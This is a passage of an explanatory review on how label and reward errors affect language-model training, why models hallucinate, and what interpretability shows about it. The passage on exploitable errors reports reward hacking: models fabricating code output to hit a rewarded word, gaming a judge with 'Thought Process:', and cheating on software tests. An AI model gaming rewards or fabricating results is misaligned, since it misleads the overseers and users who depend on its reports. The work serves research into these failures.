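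The type of error matters more. Plesner and colleagues drew new random flips each time a problem came up, so correct signals were likely to follow a wrong one. A wrong answer in a key gives the same wrong signal every time. The wrong answers that Zhu and Kang used also came from the model itself, so it already tended to give them. It received 149 percent more reward with the wrong key than with the correct one, and training strengthened its existing mistakes. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers rose, dropping 1.5 points when 10 percent were wrong and 9.8 points when all were wrong.

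Zhu and Kang also tried the loss correction described above, adapted to reinforcement learning. It did not help, even when they gave it the true error rate, because the method assumes that errors don't depend on the question.

Even random flips can have different effects, depending on whether they reverse the rewards of a whole group or of individual responses. Plesner and colleagues compared the two at a rate of 10 percent. The best score fell from 0.900 to 0.891 with group flips and to 0.864 with individual flips, though each figure comes from a few runs. Lv and colleagues had left out individual flips because they expected them only to slow learning.

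The formula for the advantage suggests why flipping individual rewards can do more harm than flipping whole groups. Flipping a whole group exactly reverses every advantage, so over many groups the correct signal keeps 1 − 2h of its strength. But if all eight responses to a problem are wrong, the correct rewards are all 0 and the model learns nothing from them. Flipping one of those rewards gives a wrong response an advantage of 2.6, more than each correct response received in the earlier example.

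The training settings also affect how much performance a model loses. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, random label flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. The study used a fixed amount of training, penalised the model for moving away from its starting point, and left out the usual limit on the size of each update. Restoring that limit recovered about 6 points in a short test.

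### Why random rewards helped Qwen

The effect of wrong labels also depends on the model. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, rewards that worked on Qwen models mostly failed on Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models. Llama-3.1-8B also collapsed when Lv and colleagues flipped 30 percent of the rewards. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, so most of what researchers know about noisy rewards may not apply to other models.

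Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons by writing Python code, although it can't run the code. Its answers were right 60.9 percent of the time when it wrote code and 28.0 percent when it didn't. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65 to over 90 percent, but that can explain only part of the observed 21.4-point improvement in accuracy. At the original accuracy rates, even writing code for every answer would raise overall accuracy only from 49.4 to 60.9 percent, a gain of 11.5 points.

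Another explanation is that Qwen had already been trained on the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6 percent of cases, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama. It completed none of the problems this way on a newer test. Wu and colleagues then trained it on freshly generated arithmetic, where only correct rewards led to steady improvement. They also found that much of Qwen's apparent gain on MATH-500 came from adapting to the prompt format, since the original model scored far better without the official chat template.

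Memorisation probably explains much of the result on MATH-500, but it can't explain all of it. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, also used newly generated problems. They took two versions of an OLMo model, one saved at the end of its main pretraining and the other shortly afterwards, when it had begun training on more task-focused text, and trained both on the same responses with the same random rewards. Over 16 runs, the later version gained 4.5 points on average with one set of responses and 13.7 with another, while the earlier version gained 0.6 and 2.9.

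One run raised the later version's score from 13.5 to 80 percent, but the averages show that this was unusual. Picking the best run requires an answer key, so someone with only random rewards could not have known which one to keep. Wu and colleagues had also found training with random rewards unstable, so the two sets of results are compatible.

Researchers still disagree about how random rewards can improve a model. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, the limit on how much one update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20 percent, a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. This might strengthen whatever the model already does often. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculate that the effect is too small to teach the model anything, and report that random rewards also improved Llama models. They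 argue that a strong model gives fewer wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce. That can't explain why Mao and colleagues' two OLMo versions differed, because both trained on identical responses.

### Errors that a model can exploit

Errors do the most damage when they reward wrong answers in a way a model can learn to exploit. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and added faults to a perfect checker. Random errors mostly delayed learning. When the checker rejected correct answers written in English, a model could avoid the fault by answering in Chinese.

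Rewarding any response that contained a particular word affected accuracy very differently depending on the word. Accuracy levelled off at 64.3 percent with "Certainly" and fell to 0.6 percent with "python", compared with 85.6 percent for a clean checker. A model can write "Certainly" and still do the sum properly, although training does little to improve it once every response earns a reward. To include "python", the models began writing code that they couldn't run and making up its output.

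The checker's error rate at the start of training would not have revealed the danger, because the models rarely wrote "python" before they had learned that it was rewarded. A model has to produce the word by chance before it can learn to use it, and the reward has to be reliable. The models did not exploit the fault when it rewarded the word only half the time.

Real checkers have similar faults. Language models that act as judges sometimes accept a response that only sounds like the start of an argument. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, training against such a judge led a model to reply with just the words "Thought Process:" in 94 percent of cases.

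### How errors pass from one model to another

Developers often train a new model on the outputs of an older one, a practice called distillation. They may ask a strong model to write worked solutions, then keep those whose final answer matches a key. If the key is wrong, as it is for the question about the neighbours' apples, this filter discards every correct solution and keeps any with a mistake that leads to the key's answer, 150. The new model then learns the faulty reasoning as well as the wrong number.

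Repeated attempts let more of these errors through. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 problems have a wrong key. On each attempt, the older model has an 80 percent chance of solving a problem and, for the 50 faulty ones, a 10 percent chance of giving the same wrong answer as the key. With one attempt per problem, the filter keeps about 760 correct solutions and 5 wrong ones, so 0.7 percent are wrong. With 16 independent attempts, nearly all of the 950 sound problems yield a correct solution, and about 41 of the faulty ones yield a wrong solution that matches the key. If the developers keep one solution per problem, 4.1 percent are wrong, close to the 5 percent in the original key.

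Preference data can spread errors in the same way. Skywork-Reward V2, the reward model that matched wrong benchmark labels unusually often, was trained on 40 million pairs from public collections. Land and Bikel note that the benchmarks come from overlapping sources.

A small amount of bad data can have a large effect if later training rewards the same behaviour. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which six models learned from a dataset where 1.2 percent of the examples showed cheating on software tests. During reinforcement learning, two models began to cheat within 100 steps, and their real performance collapsed. Removing the examples that did not actually solve the task prevented this.

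A model can also pick up errors from labels it produces itself. In one method, the model answers each problem many times, its most common answer becomes the label, and responses that match the label are rewarded. In an early test of this method, only 37 percent of the labels were correct at the start, but 92 percent of the rewards were, because wrong answers tend to vary. If 3 of 16 responses share a wrong answer and the other 13 are wrong in different ways, the label is wrong, but 13 of the 16 rewards are right because those 13 responses correctly go unrewarded.

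That advantage disappears as the model's answers become more alike. In one long run that Gupta and Joshi cite, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80 to 48 percent within 260 steps. Rewards kept rising because the model's answers matched each other more often, even though fewer of them were correct.

Leaving out doubtful labels may help. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that when a model answered each problem 64 times, its most frequent answers were usually right and its rarest usually wrong. Answers of medium frequency could be either, so the paper recommends using them as little as possible. But frequency can't reveal a mistake that the model makes almost every time.

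Finding such mistakes requires labels from outside the model, but it may not require many. In another experiment in the survey, researchers prevented collapse by providing correct answers for 20 percent of the problems when they chose those problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random.

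## Why does a model make things up even when its training text is correct?

In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots, "What does PGGB stand for?" (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were made up. The letters can stand for the Production Guild of Great Britain, but "I don't know" would also have been a good answer.

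A model can copy a false statement from its training text, just as it can learn a wrong label. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, proved that pretraining pushes a model towards hallucination, here meaning plausible but false statements, even if every sentence in the training text is true. Their argument appeared in a preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), and then in *Nature* in April 2026.

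The theorem concerns models that come close to the aim of pretraining, which is to match the probabilities of text in general, including text the model hasn't seen. It needs this restriction because a model can avoid ever stating anything false by answering "I don't know" to everything, or by only reciting sentences from its error-free training text. Neither of these models achieves the aim of pretraining.

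### Turning a text generator into a classifier

A language model gives every possible text a probability, so it can also sort true texts from false ones. Anyone using it this way picks a threshold, accepts the texts whose probability is above it, and rejects the rest. To test this classifier, Kalai and colleagues imagine a mixture. Half the items are true texts, drawn as often as they occur in the source of the training text, and half are false texts picked evenly at random. If the classifier makes many mistakes on this mixture, the same model must produce many false statements when it writes:

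err ≥ 2 × mis − |V| / |E| − δ

- err is the probability that a text written by the model is false.
- mis is the share of the test mixture that the classifier gets wrong.
- V is the set of plausible texts that are valid, E is the set of plausible texts that are false, and |V| and |E| are the numbers of texts in them. "I don't know" counts as valid.
- δ is a calibration term. Let T be the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above the threshold, 1/|E|. Then δ is the difference between how often the model writes a text from T and how often such a text occurs in the source of the training text.

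For example, suppose the only possible texts are 365 statements of one person's birthday, and a model has no information about which is true. It gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all. The classifier is right about the false half of the mixture and wrong about the true half, so mis is ½. No text is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.73 percent. The actual rate, 364/365, also rounds to 99.73 percent.

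The proof looks separately at the classifier's two kinds of mistake:

1. **False texts that it accepts.** Each false text makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test mixture. The model writes an accepted text with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. These texts therefore add at least twice as much to err as to mis.
2. **True texts that it rejects.** True texts fill half the mixture, so twice the share of these mistakes equals the share of the training source that lies at or below the threshold. The model's own output at or below the threshold differs from that share by at most δ. True texts can account for at most |V|/|E| of this output, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must be false.

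Adding the two parts gives the theorem. A more general version, for answers to questions, replaces |V| with the largest number of valid answers to any question and |E| with the smallest number of false ones. The bound is strong when there are many more wrong answers than right ones, as with dates. It gives no information for a true-or-false question, which has only one wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate theorem for multiple-choice questions.

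### Why pretraining keeps the calibration term small

The bound does not always imply errors for the model that always answers "I don't know". If the training source always states the birthday, this model's answer is always above the threshold but never occurs in the source. δ is then 1, and the bound falls below zero.

Pretraining tends to reduce this mismatch. Suppose the model produces texts above the threshold too rarely. Raising all their probabilities by the same small factor, and lowering the others to compensate, would reduce the pretraining loss. δ equals how steeply the loss changes as that factor moves away from 1, so once training reaches a point where this adjustment no longer helps, δ must be close to zero.

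This is a weak form of calibration, because it compares totals at a single threshold. A model that spreads its probability evenly over all texts, true and false, also has a δ of zero. There is also evidence for stronger forms of calibration. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the pretrained model's probabilities closely matched how often it was right.

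### Facts that follow no pattern

The theorem turns a question about hallucination into one about classification, namely which true statements are hard to tell from false ones. Correct spellings are easy to recognise because they follow patterns that recur throughout the text, but birthdays are hard because they follow no such pattern. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares the problem to labelling photographs of pets with each pet's birthday. With enough photographs, an algorithm can learn to separate cats from dogs, but no amount of training will let it work out a pet's birthday from a picture.

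The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Kalai, the paper's lead author, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn.

How often a pretrained model makes such errors depends on how many facts are missing from its training text. Nobody can count missing facts directly, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate their share, and I. J. Good published the method in 1953. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 8 of them belong to species that appear only once in the notebook, the Good-Turing estimate is that the next bird has an 8 percent chance of belonging to a new species. This is because a record picked at random from the 100 and treated as the latest has an 8 percent chance of being the only one of its species, in which case the species would have been new.

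The same reasoning applies to facts. The singleton rate is the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples. Suppose the training text mentions birthdays 100 times. Einstein's appears 50 times, ten other people's appear three times each, and 20 people's appear once. The singleton rate is 20 out of 100, or 20 percent, even though 20 of the 31 people appear only once. The next mention has about a 20 percent chance of being about someone new.

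A pretrained model imitates this text, so about 20 percent of the birthdays it states should belong to people whose birthdays it has not seen. It can only guess those dates, so it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. The number of singletons indicates how many facts are missing from the training text. The singletons themselves need not cause errors, since a model could memorise them all.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved the first version of this bound, which left out questions and abstention. The Nature version includes both. With probability of at least 99 percent,

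err ≥ sr − 2 / |E| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

where sr is the singleton rate, |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of training examples. For birthdays, |E| is 364. With a singleton rate of 20 percent and 100 million examples, the result is

0.20 − 2/364 − (35 + 110.5)/10,000 − δ = 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ ≈ 0.18 − δ

A calibrated model would therefore give a false birthday at least 18 percent of the time. The correction for sampling shrinks slowly as the number of examples grows, so with only a million examples the bound is about 8 percent. The 20 percent singleton rate is an illustration, since nobody outside the companies can count the singletons in a commercial model's training text.

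The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, starts from the fact that a birthday missing from the training text can't affect the trained model. The proof can therefore treat the date as if it were drawn at random after training, and no training method can predict a draw that hasn't happened yet. The supplement also describes a calibrated model that nearly reaches the bound. It memorises every answer it has seen. For the rest, it guesses at random, giving an answer as often as the training source would. In the birthday example, its error rate is at most 20.1 percent.

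Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve the problem. When a writer says they don't know someone's birthday, the text records a gap in the writer's knowledge, not in what the model has learned. A model that imitates its text will say "I don't know" about as often as people do, but not necessarily on the questions it can't answer.

National capitals, by contrast, each appear many times in the training text, so the singleton rate is zero. The bound then falls below zero and places no limit on accuracy. Models rarely get capitals wrong, which fits the theory, but the bound doesn't predict this success.

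A test on scientific papers found the same contrast between common and rare facts. In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the titles and years of 9,108 papers and asked who wrote them. Of the names on either the true list or the model's list, more than 98 percent were invented or missing for rarely cited papers, compared with less than 37 percent for highly cited ones. Citation counts only approximate how often a paper appears in the training text, but Zhong and colleagues checked two large open collections of such text and found that highly cited papers appeared more often. The prompt asked only for names, which left the models little room to abstain, so these figures measure how well the models recall authors rather than how often they would invent them in normal use.

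### When the model is a poor fit for the task

Rare facts can't explain every hallucination. Kalai and colleagues report in their preprint that DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". Other models gave answers as high as 7. The correct answer is 1, which anyone who can read the word can work out.

The likely cause is that the model receives the word as tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as letters, and nothing in the token "SEE" shows how it is spelled. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. Kalai and colleagues assume that both models had similar training data. If so, V3's error came from how it handled the question rather than from a lack of information.

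The theorem also covers models that can't separate valid answers from false ones under any setting of their internal numbers. For such a model, mis is large however much text it is trained on. A clear example is the trigram model, a type common in the 1980s and 1990s that predicted each word from the two words before it. Suppose the training text contains "She lost it and was completely out of her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of his mind" equally often. A trigram model predicts the pronoun from "out of" alone, so it can't distinguish the two sentences. It will produce the wrong pronoun at least half the time, even if the training text contains each sentence a million times.

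Chatbots are known for inventing references to books and articles, which is harder to explain because publications seem unlikely to be singletons. They turn up on authors' web pages, in CVs and in other papers. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a poor way to store such records, less reliable than a database of titles built from the same text.

The results of Zhong and colleagues partly support this. When the models chose from a list of possible authors instead of supplying names, they did well enough for Zhong and colleagues to conclude that most failures came from trouble retrieving what the models had learned, not from missing knowledge. But multiple-choice tests can overstate knowledge, because a model may rule out options on other grounds. Publications are also mentioned less widely than Kalai and colleagues assume. Of the 1.92 million papers Zhong and colleagues collected,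 37 percent had at most two citations, and such papers hardly ever appeared in the open training text. Missing facts and poor storage probably both contribute to errors about obscure papers. Poor storage better explains the errors about highly cited papers, where the models still got up to about a third of the names wrong.

The preprint also mentions other causes. No model can decrypt a well-encrypted message without the key, so any specific answer it gives will almost certainly be wrong. An unusual question can also resemble a common one with a different answer, as when someone asks whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier.

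### Do the assumptions hold?

Kalai and colleagues assume, among other simplifications, that the training text contains no errors and that there is only one way to state each fact. Neither assumption holds for real text, but they argue that this should lead to more hallucinations, so the lower bound would still hold. The argument is convincing for errors in the text, but different wordings mainly make singletons harder to count, since someone has to recognise that two sentences state the same fact.

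They also assume that users' questions cover the same subjects, in the same proportions, as the model's training text. A model will give fewer false birthdays than the bound predicts if users ask mostly about famous people, and more if they ask about their neighbours.

The most important assumption is that facts are arbitrary. A birthday is close to random, but many facts are partly predictable. Someone who knows chemistry can guess better about an unknown compound than about an unknown birthday. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) points out that in the 2023 version of the theory, a model could almost never state a new truth. That version treats every unseen statement as equally likely to be true, and nearly all of them are false.

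Uzunoglu and colleagues instead allow for a set of educated guesses, each with a moderate chance of being right. If that chance is one half, a model making such guesses will produce, on average, one discovery for every hallucination. They tested the idea by training models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and DNA changes with given effects, then comparing the proposals with results published after the models' original training. Training sets with more singletons led to more correct discoveries. Preventing a model from making any statements beyond its training text would therefore prevent discoveries as well as hallucinations.

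The remaining assumption is that the model is calibrated. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, proved that under the 2023 assumptions, a model that gives any probability to statements outside its training text will almost certainly hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. Poor calibration helps only if it makes the model stick more closely to what it has seen. The proof treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be true, so it applies better to facts like birthdays than to facts about chemistry.

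### Experiments with singletons

Miao and Kearns (*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, 2025) tested the singleton bound by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They started with very simple models that predict each item in a list from the one before it. Each list gave a film's actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. Such a model hallucinates when it joins the first half of one film's list to the second half of another's. As the share of singletons rose from 0 to 100 percent, the hallucination rate rose almost in a straight line from about 0 to about 50 percent.

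The hallucination rate can stay below 100 percent even with nothing but singletons, because the bound subtracts a term for miscalibration, and the models became less calibrated as singletons became more common. At the observed hallucination rate of 50 percent, the bound requires a miscalibration of at least about 50 percent. The experiment is therefore consistent with the theory, but it also shows that the singleton rate alone is a poor guide to the exact number of errors.

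Miao and Kearns then trained four small language models, versions of T5 and GPT-2, on invented biographies with several wordings for each fact. Again, fewer singletons meant fewer hallucinations. They also deliberately made the models less calibrated by repeating some training examples. In one T5 model, showing 5 percent of the examples ten times near the end of training cut hallucinations by about 40 percent. Accuracy on direct questions did not fall, but it stopped improving, while in normal training it kept rising slowly.

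The repetition made the model produce the facts it had seen most often more, and doubtful ones less. This supports the claim that calibration and hallucination are linked, but repetition is not a very dependable remedy. The GPT-2 models hallucinated 8 to 10 percent less when the repetition came at the start of training, but more when it came at the end. All of these models are tiny by current standards, and the facts were synthetic or highly structured. The journal's reviewers were Kalai and Vempala, who know the theory very well but have an interest in seeing it confirmed.

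### Why the bound doesn't cover finished chatbots

The inequality holds for any model, but it guarantees errors only when δ is small. Pretraining keeps δ small, but post-training can increase it. For example, a chatbot that learns to answer "I don't know" about obscure birthdays no longer imitates its training text, so its δ grows and the lower bound on its errors falls. Kalai and colleagues state that a well-trained assistant should not hallucinate, so it "should be poorly calibrated" as measured by δ.

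Calibration has two meanings here. A model is calibrated in the usual sense, which is normally desirable, when its stated probabilities match how often it is right. Such a model could use those probabilities to decide when to abstain, but it would still have a large δ because it would leave out doubtful statements that its training source contains.

The three chatbots that invented meanings for PGGB had all been through post-training. The theorem explains where their tendency to guess came from, but not why it remained after post-training. Kalai and colleagues blame its persistence on tests that give no credit for abstaining.

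### Is hallucination inevitable?

Several papers claim to prove that it is. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, use diagonalization, a method that Georg Cantor introduced to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. They list all possible models of a certain kind, list all possible questions, and then construct a set of correct answers on which every model fails at least once:

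| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 2 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 3 | no | yes | **no** |
| Correct answer | no | no | yes |

The correct answer to question 1 is defined as the opposite of model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as the opposite of model 2's, and so on. Every model on the list therefore gets at least one question wrong, however long the list is. In a variant of the argument, every model gets infinitely many questions wrong.

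The proof is valid, but it shows only that each model would fail to reproduce some possible set of correct answers. It doesn't show that the questions people actually ask have such answers. It also counts any output other than the single correct one as a hallucination, which is much broader than making up a birthday. Xu and colleagues note that a model that never answers will never hallucinate, and that their main theorem doesn't apply to models with access to outside knowledge.

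*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) adds a more concrete case. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. A language model is a program, so if it answers "yes" or "no" to every such question, it must be wrong on infinitely many of them. These are real questions, similar to ones programmers ask. But the proof applies only to a model that must answer "yes" or "no". A model that may also answer "I don't know" could check the simple cases and decline the rest.

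A model can fail on infinitely many questions and still fail rarely. There are infinitely many questions longer than a million words, for example, but hardly anyone will ever type one. A 2025 reply to Xu and colleagues makes this point in its title, *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*.

Kalai and colleagues dispute the claim that hallucination is inevitable by describing a system that looks up answers in a database, uses a calculator for sums, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and the sum of 3 and 8, and it never makes anything up. In their view, hallucination is inevitable only for pretrained models. This counterexample refutes the general claim. But apart from sums, the system can give only the answers its makers put in, and people use language models because they can answer more than that.

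Theorists have also studied whether a program can produce new output without endless errors. The program sees more and more valid sentences from an unknown language, which can be any set of strings, and has to produce new valid sentences. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a program can do this with only a finite number of errors if the candidate languages can be arranged in a list. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) builds on that proof and shows that for some larger collections no program succeeds, even if it is allowed to hallucinate at any rate. Kalai and colleagues cite results showing that, for many types of language, a program that goes beyond its examples must either produce some invalid sentences or leave out some valid ones.

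*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) poses the most serious challenge to the abstention reply. It assumes that the training data is perfect, that the model has seen every fact in a finite set, and that the model may reject everything else. The only restriction is limited memory. The model has to give each plausible statement a confidence score, and false statements vastly outnumber facts. Guo and Li prove that the best use of the memory, measured by the standard loss, gives the same high confidence to every fact and to some false statements. The scores don't separate those false statements from facts, so the model can't use them to decide when to abstain.

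Their formula also gives the memory needed to avoid this. A model that recognises every fact but wrongly accepts a share ε of the false statements needs at least log₂(1/ε) bits of memory per fact. Limiting ε to 1 percent takes 6.6 bits. If there are 1,000 plausible false statements for every fact, the model will still accept ten of them per fact. Reducing that to one takes 10 bits, and each further halving takes another bit.

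Storing one extra bit for each of 100 million facts takes only 12.5 megabytes, a tiny amount for a model with billions of adjustable numbers. The result therefore matters only if training leaves little of the model's capacity for such facts. Guo and Li argue that it does, because learning grammar and reasoning reduces the training loss more and so takes priority. In their experiments, small models trained on random strings and larger models fine-tuned on book identification numbers tended to give high confidence to some false entries.

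Limited memory doesn't make hallucination inevitable, because a model can raise its threshold for answering and abstain more often. But it will then also decline some questions about facts it has stored. The number depends on how well its internal signals separate those facts from statements that merely sound right.

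## What happens inside a model as it makes something up?

A language model produces true and false sentences the same way, one token at a time, without checking them against a record of facts. But researchers have found signals inside models that partly distinguish the questions a model can answer from those it can't. Several recent studies try to explain why models often answer the questions they can't answer correctly.

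### Choosing one token at a time

To produce each token, a model goes through three steps:

1. **Score every token.** The text so far passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward block, which contains thousands of neurons, transforms the result. After the last layer, every token in the vocabulary has a score.
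2. **Turn the scores into probabilities.** Higher scores give higher probabilities, and the probabilities add up to 1.
3. **Pick a token.** The program usually draws one at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and returns to step 1.

The formula for step 2, as *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) gives it, is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

where zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature, a setting that the developer or user can often change.

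Facts the model has learned affect the scores in step 1. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) traced how this happens in Google's Gemma 2 models. Early attention heads gather the parts of a name at its last token, and later heads extract facts about the named person or thing and move them to the position where the model predicts the answer. If the model learned no such fact, step 1 still scores every token, and step 3 still picks one.

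Suppose a model has to complete the sentence "She was born on", and each date is a single token. For a famous person, the model might give the right date a probability of 98 percent and split the rest among the other 364 dates. For someone whose birthday it never learned, it might give one date 1 percent and each of the others about 0.27 percent. The outputs could be "She was born on 14 March" and "She was born on 3 July", which sound equally sure because the probabilities don't appear in the text. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai in three attempts, as a model with many nearly equal options would.

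### What temperature can change

Lowering the temperature favours the tokens that already have the highest scores, and raising it evens out the probabilities. At a temperature of 0, the program always picks the top token. In the birthday example, the formula gives:

| Temperature | Learned birthday: probability of the right date | Unknown birthday: probability of the top date |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
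| 0.5 | over 99.99% | 3.6% |
| 1 | 98% | 1% |
| 2 | 27% | 0.5% |

At temperature 0, the model gives the same date for the unknown birthday every time. This consistency can look like knowledge even if the date is only a guess, with a 364 in 365 chance of being wrong. At a high temperature, the model starts to give wrong dates even for birthdays it has learned.

Experiments support both halves of the table. *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) retested models on questions they had answered correctly, asking each one ten more times at various temperatures. Accuracy fell as temperature rose, by over 60 percent in some small models. Accuracy could hardly rise on questions the models had already answered correctly, so the experiment measures only the harm from high temperatures. *HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark of long conversations, found that temperature had a negligible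 effect on hallucination.

Temperature also has a small effect when models answer questions about a document. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. Temperature 0 gave the best accuracy in only 60 percent of them. For a given model, the best and worst temperatures rarely differed by more than 3 percentage points, while the best and worst models differed by over 70.

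### How one wrong token leads to others

Each token becomes part of the input for the next one, so an early mistake affects everything after it. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) tested this with three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. One set was on whether a number was prime, another on whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and the third on whether a list of flights connected two cities.

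GPT-4 and the ChatGPT of the time began more than 95 percent of their answers with "Yes" or "No". Questions like these usually take several steps of working, but the models had to settle the answer in a single token. ChatGPT answered 40 percent of the questions correctly, and GPT-4 answered 17 percent correctly. They then justified their wrong answers with more false statements. GPT-4 gave 13 × 745 = 9677 as the reason that 9677 was not prime. The product is 9685, and when the researchers asked separately whether 13 was a factor of 9677, GPT-4 answered that it wasn't.

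In separate conversations, ChatGPT recognised 67 percent of its own false claims and GPT-4 recognised 87 percent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models made these claims to stay consistent with their first word, not because they lacked the knowledge. The questions about prime numbers are weaker evidence for this than those about senators and flights. Every number was prime, so a model that always said "no" would get every original question wrong and every follow-up right. Always giving the same answer can't explain the results on senators and flights, where the wrong first answer was "yes" and the right follow-up answer was "no".

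Changing the temperature didn't help, but adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt did. Errors disappeared on the senator questions and fell to at most 10 percent on the prime number questions and 30 percent on the flight questions. By default, reasoning models now write out their working before they answer. The working can also contain a wrong step, and later steps may build on it. In one attempt at a flight question, ChatGPT listed three flights from a city that had only two, then chose the one that didn't exist.

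Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, looked for the same effect in long answers from newer open models, using a version of Claude with web search to check each claim. In Alibaba's Qwen3 models, an unsupported claim made the next claim more likely to be unsupported, by a factor of 1.08 in the smallest model, which has 0.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and 1.71 in one with 8 billion. After a supported claim, the 8-billion model's next claim was unsupported 29 percent of the time, which implies about 50 percent after an unsupported one.

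Hard topics could produce the same pattern, since a model that has learned little about a subject will get many claims wrong in a row. Chakrabarti therefore repeated the comparison using only answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, and the effect remained. An intervention gave more direct evidence by having a stronger model follow the text as it was written. Wherever the two models disagreed sharply, the program made the tokens with the most unusual disagreement less likely. With the best setting for each model, this removed 35 to 74 percent of the unsupported claims in the rest of the answer. The method held the average disagreement constant, but some of the benefit may still come from the stronger model's knowledge.

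Chakrabarti also found that the spread of the model's probabilities jumped at the first unsupported claim and fell by half within one token. A model can therefore look certain again almost immediately after making something up.

The paper says that bigger models are "less reliable", but its own figures don't support this as a general statement. On one set of questions, the largest Qwen3 model, with 32 billion parameters, got worse faster over the course of an answer than the smallest, but was still far more accurate at the end. Its share of unsupported claims rose by 153 percent, from 11 percent to roughly 28 percent, while the smallest model's share rose by 14 percent, from 63 percent to roughly 72 percent.

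### When a name seems familiar

A model could avoid the first mistake by declining to answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes part of how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The researchers looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to particular concepts, and traced how they affect one another. They found that a "can't answer" signal is on by default when a user asks a question. If the question is about a well-known person, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, "known entity" features suppress that signal and the model answers. If it is about Michael Batkin, a made-up name, nothing suppresses the signal and the model declines.

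To test this explanation, the researchers switched on the "known answer" features for the question about Batkin. The model then said quite consistently that Batkin plays chess.

The same thing can happen without interference when a model has learned to recognise a name but little else about the person. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper by other people. Some of the "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

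The default of declining to answer comes from post-training. Without the usual chat format, the same model completes "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball". The explanation is incomplete. Switching on the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

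Ferrando and colleagues had already found similar signals in Gemma 2 and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of separate directions. One direction was active for names like LeBron James and *12 Angry Men*. Another was active for the invented player Wilson Brown, the title *20 Angry Men* and the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

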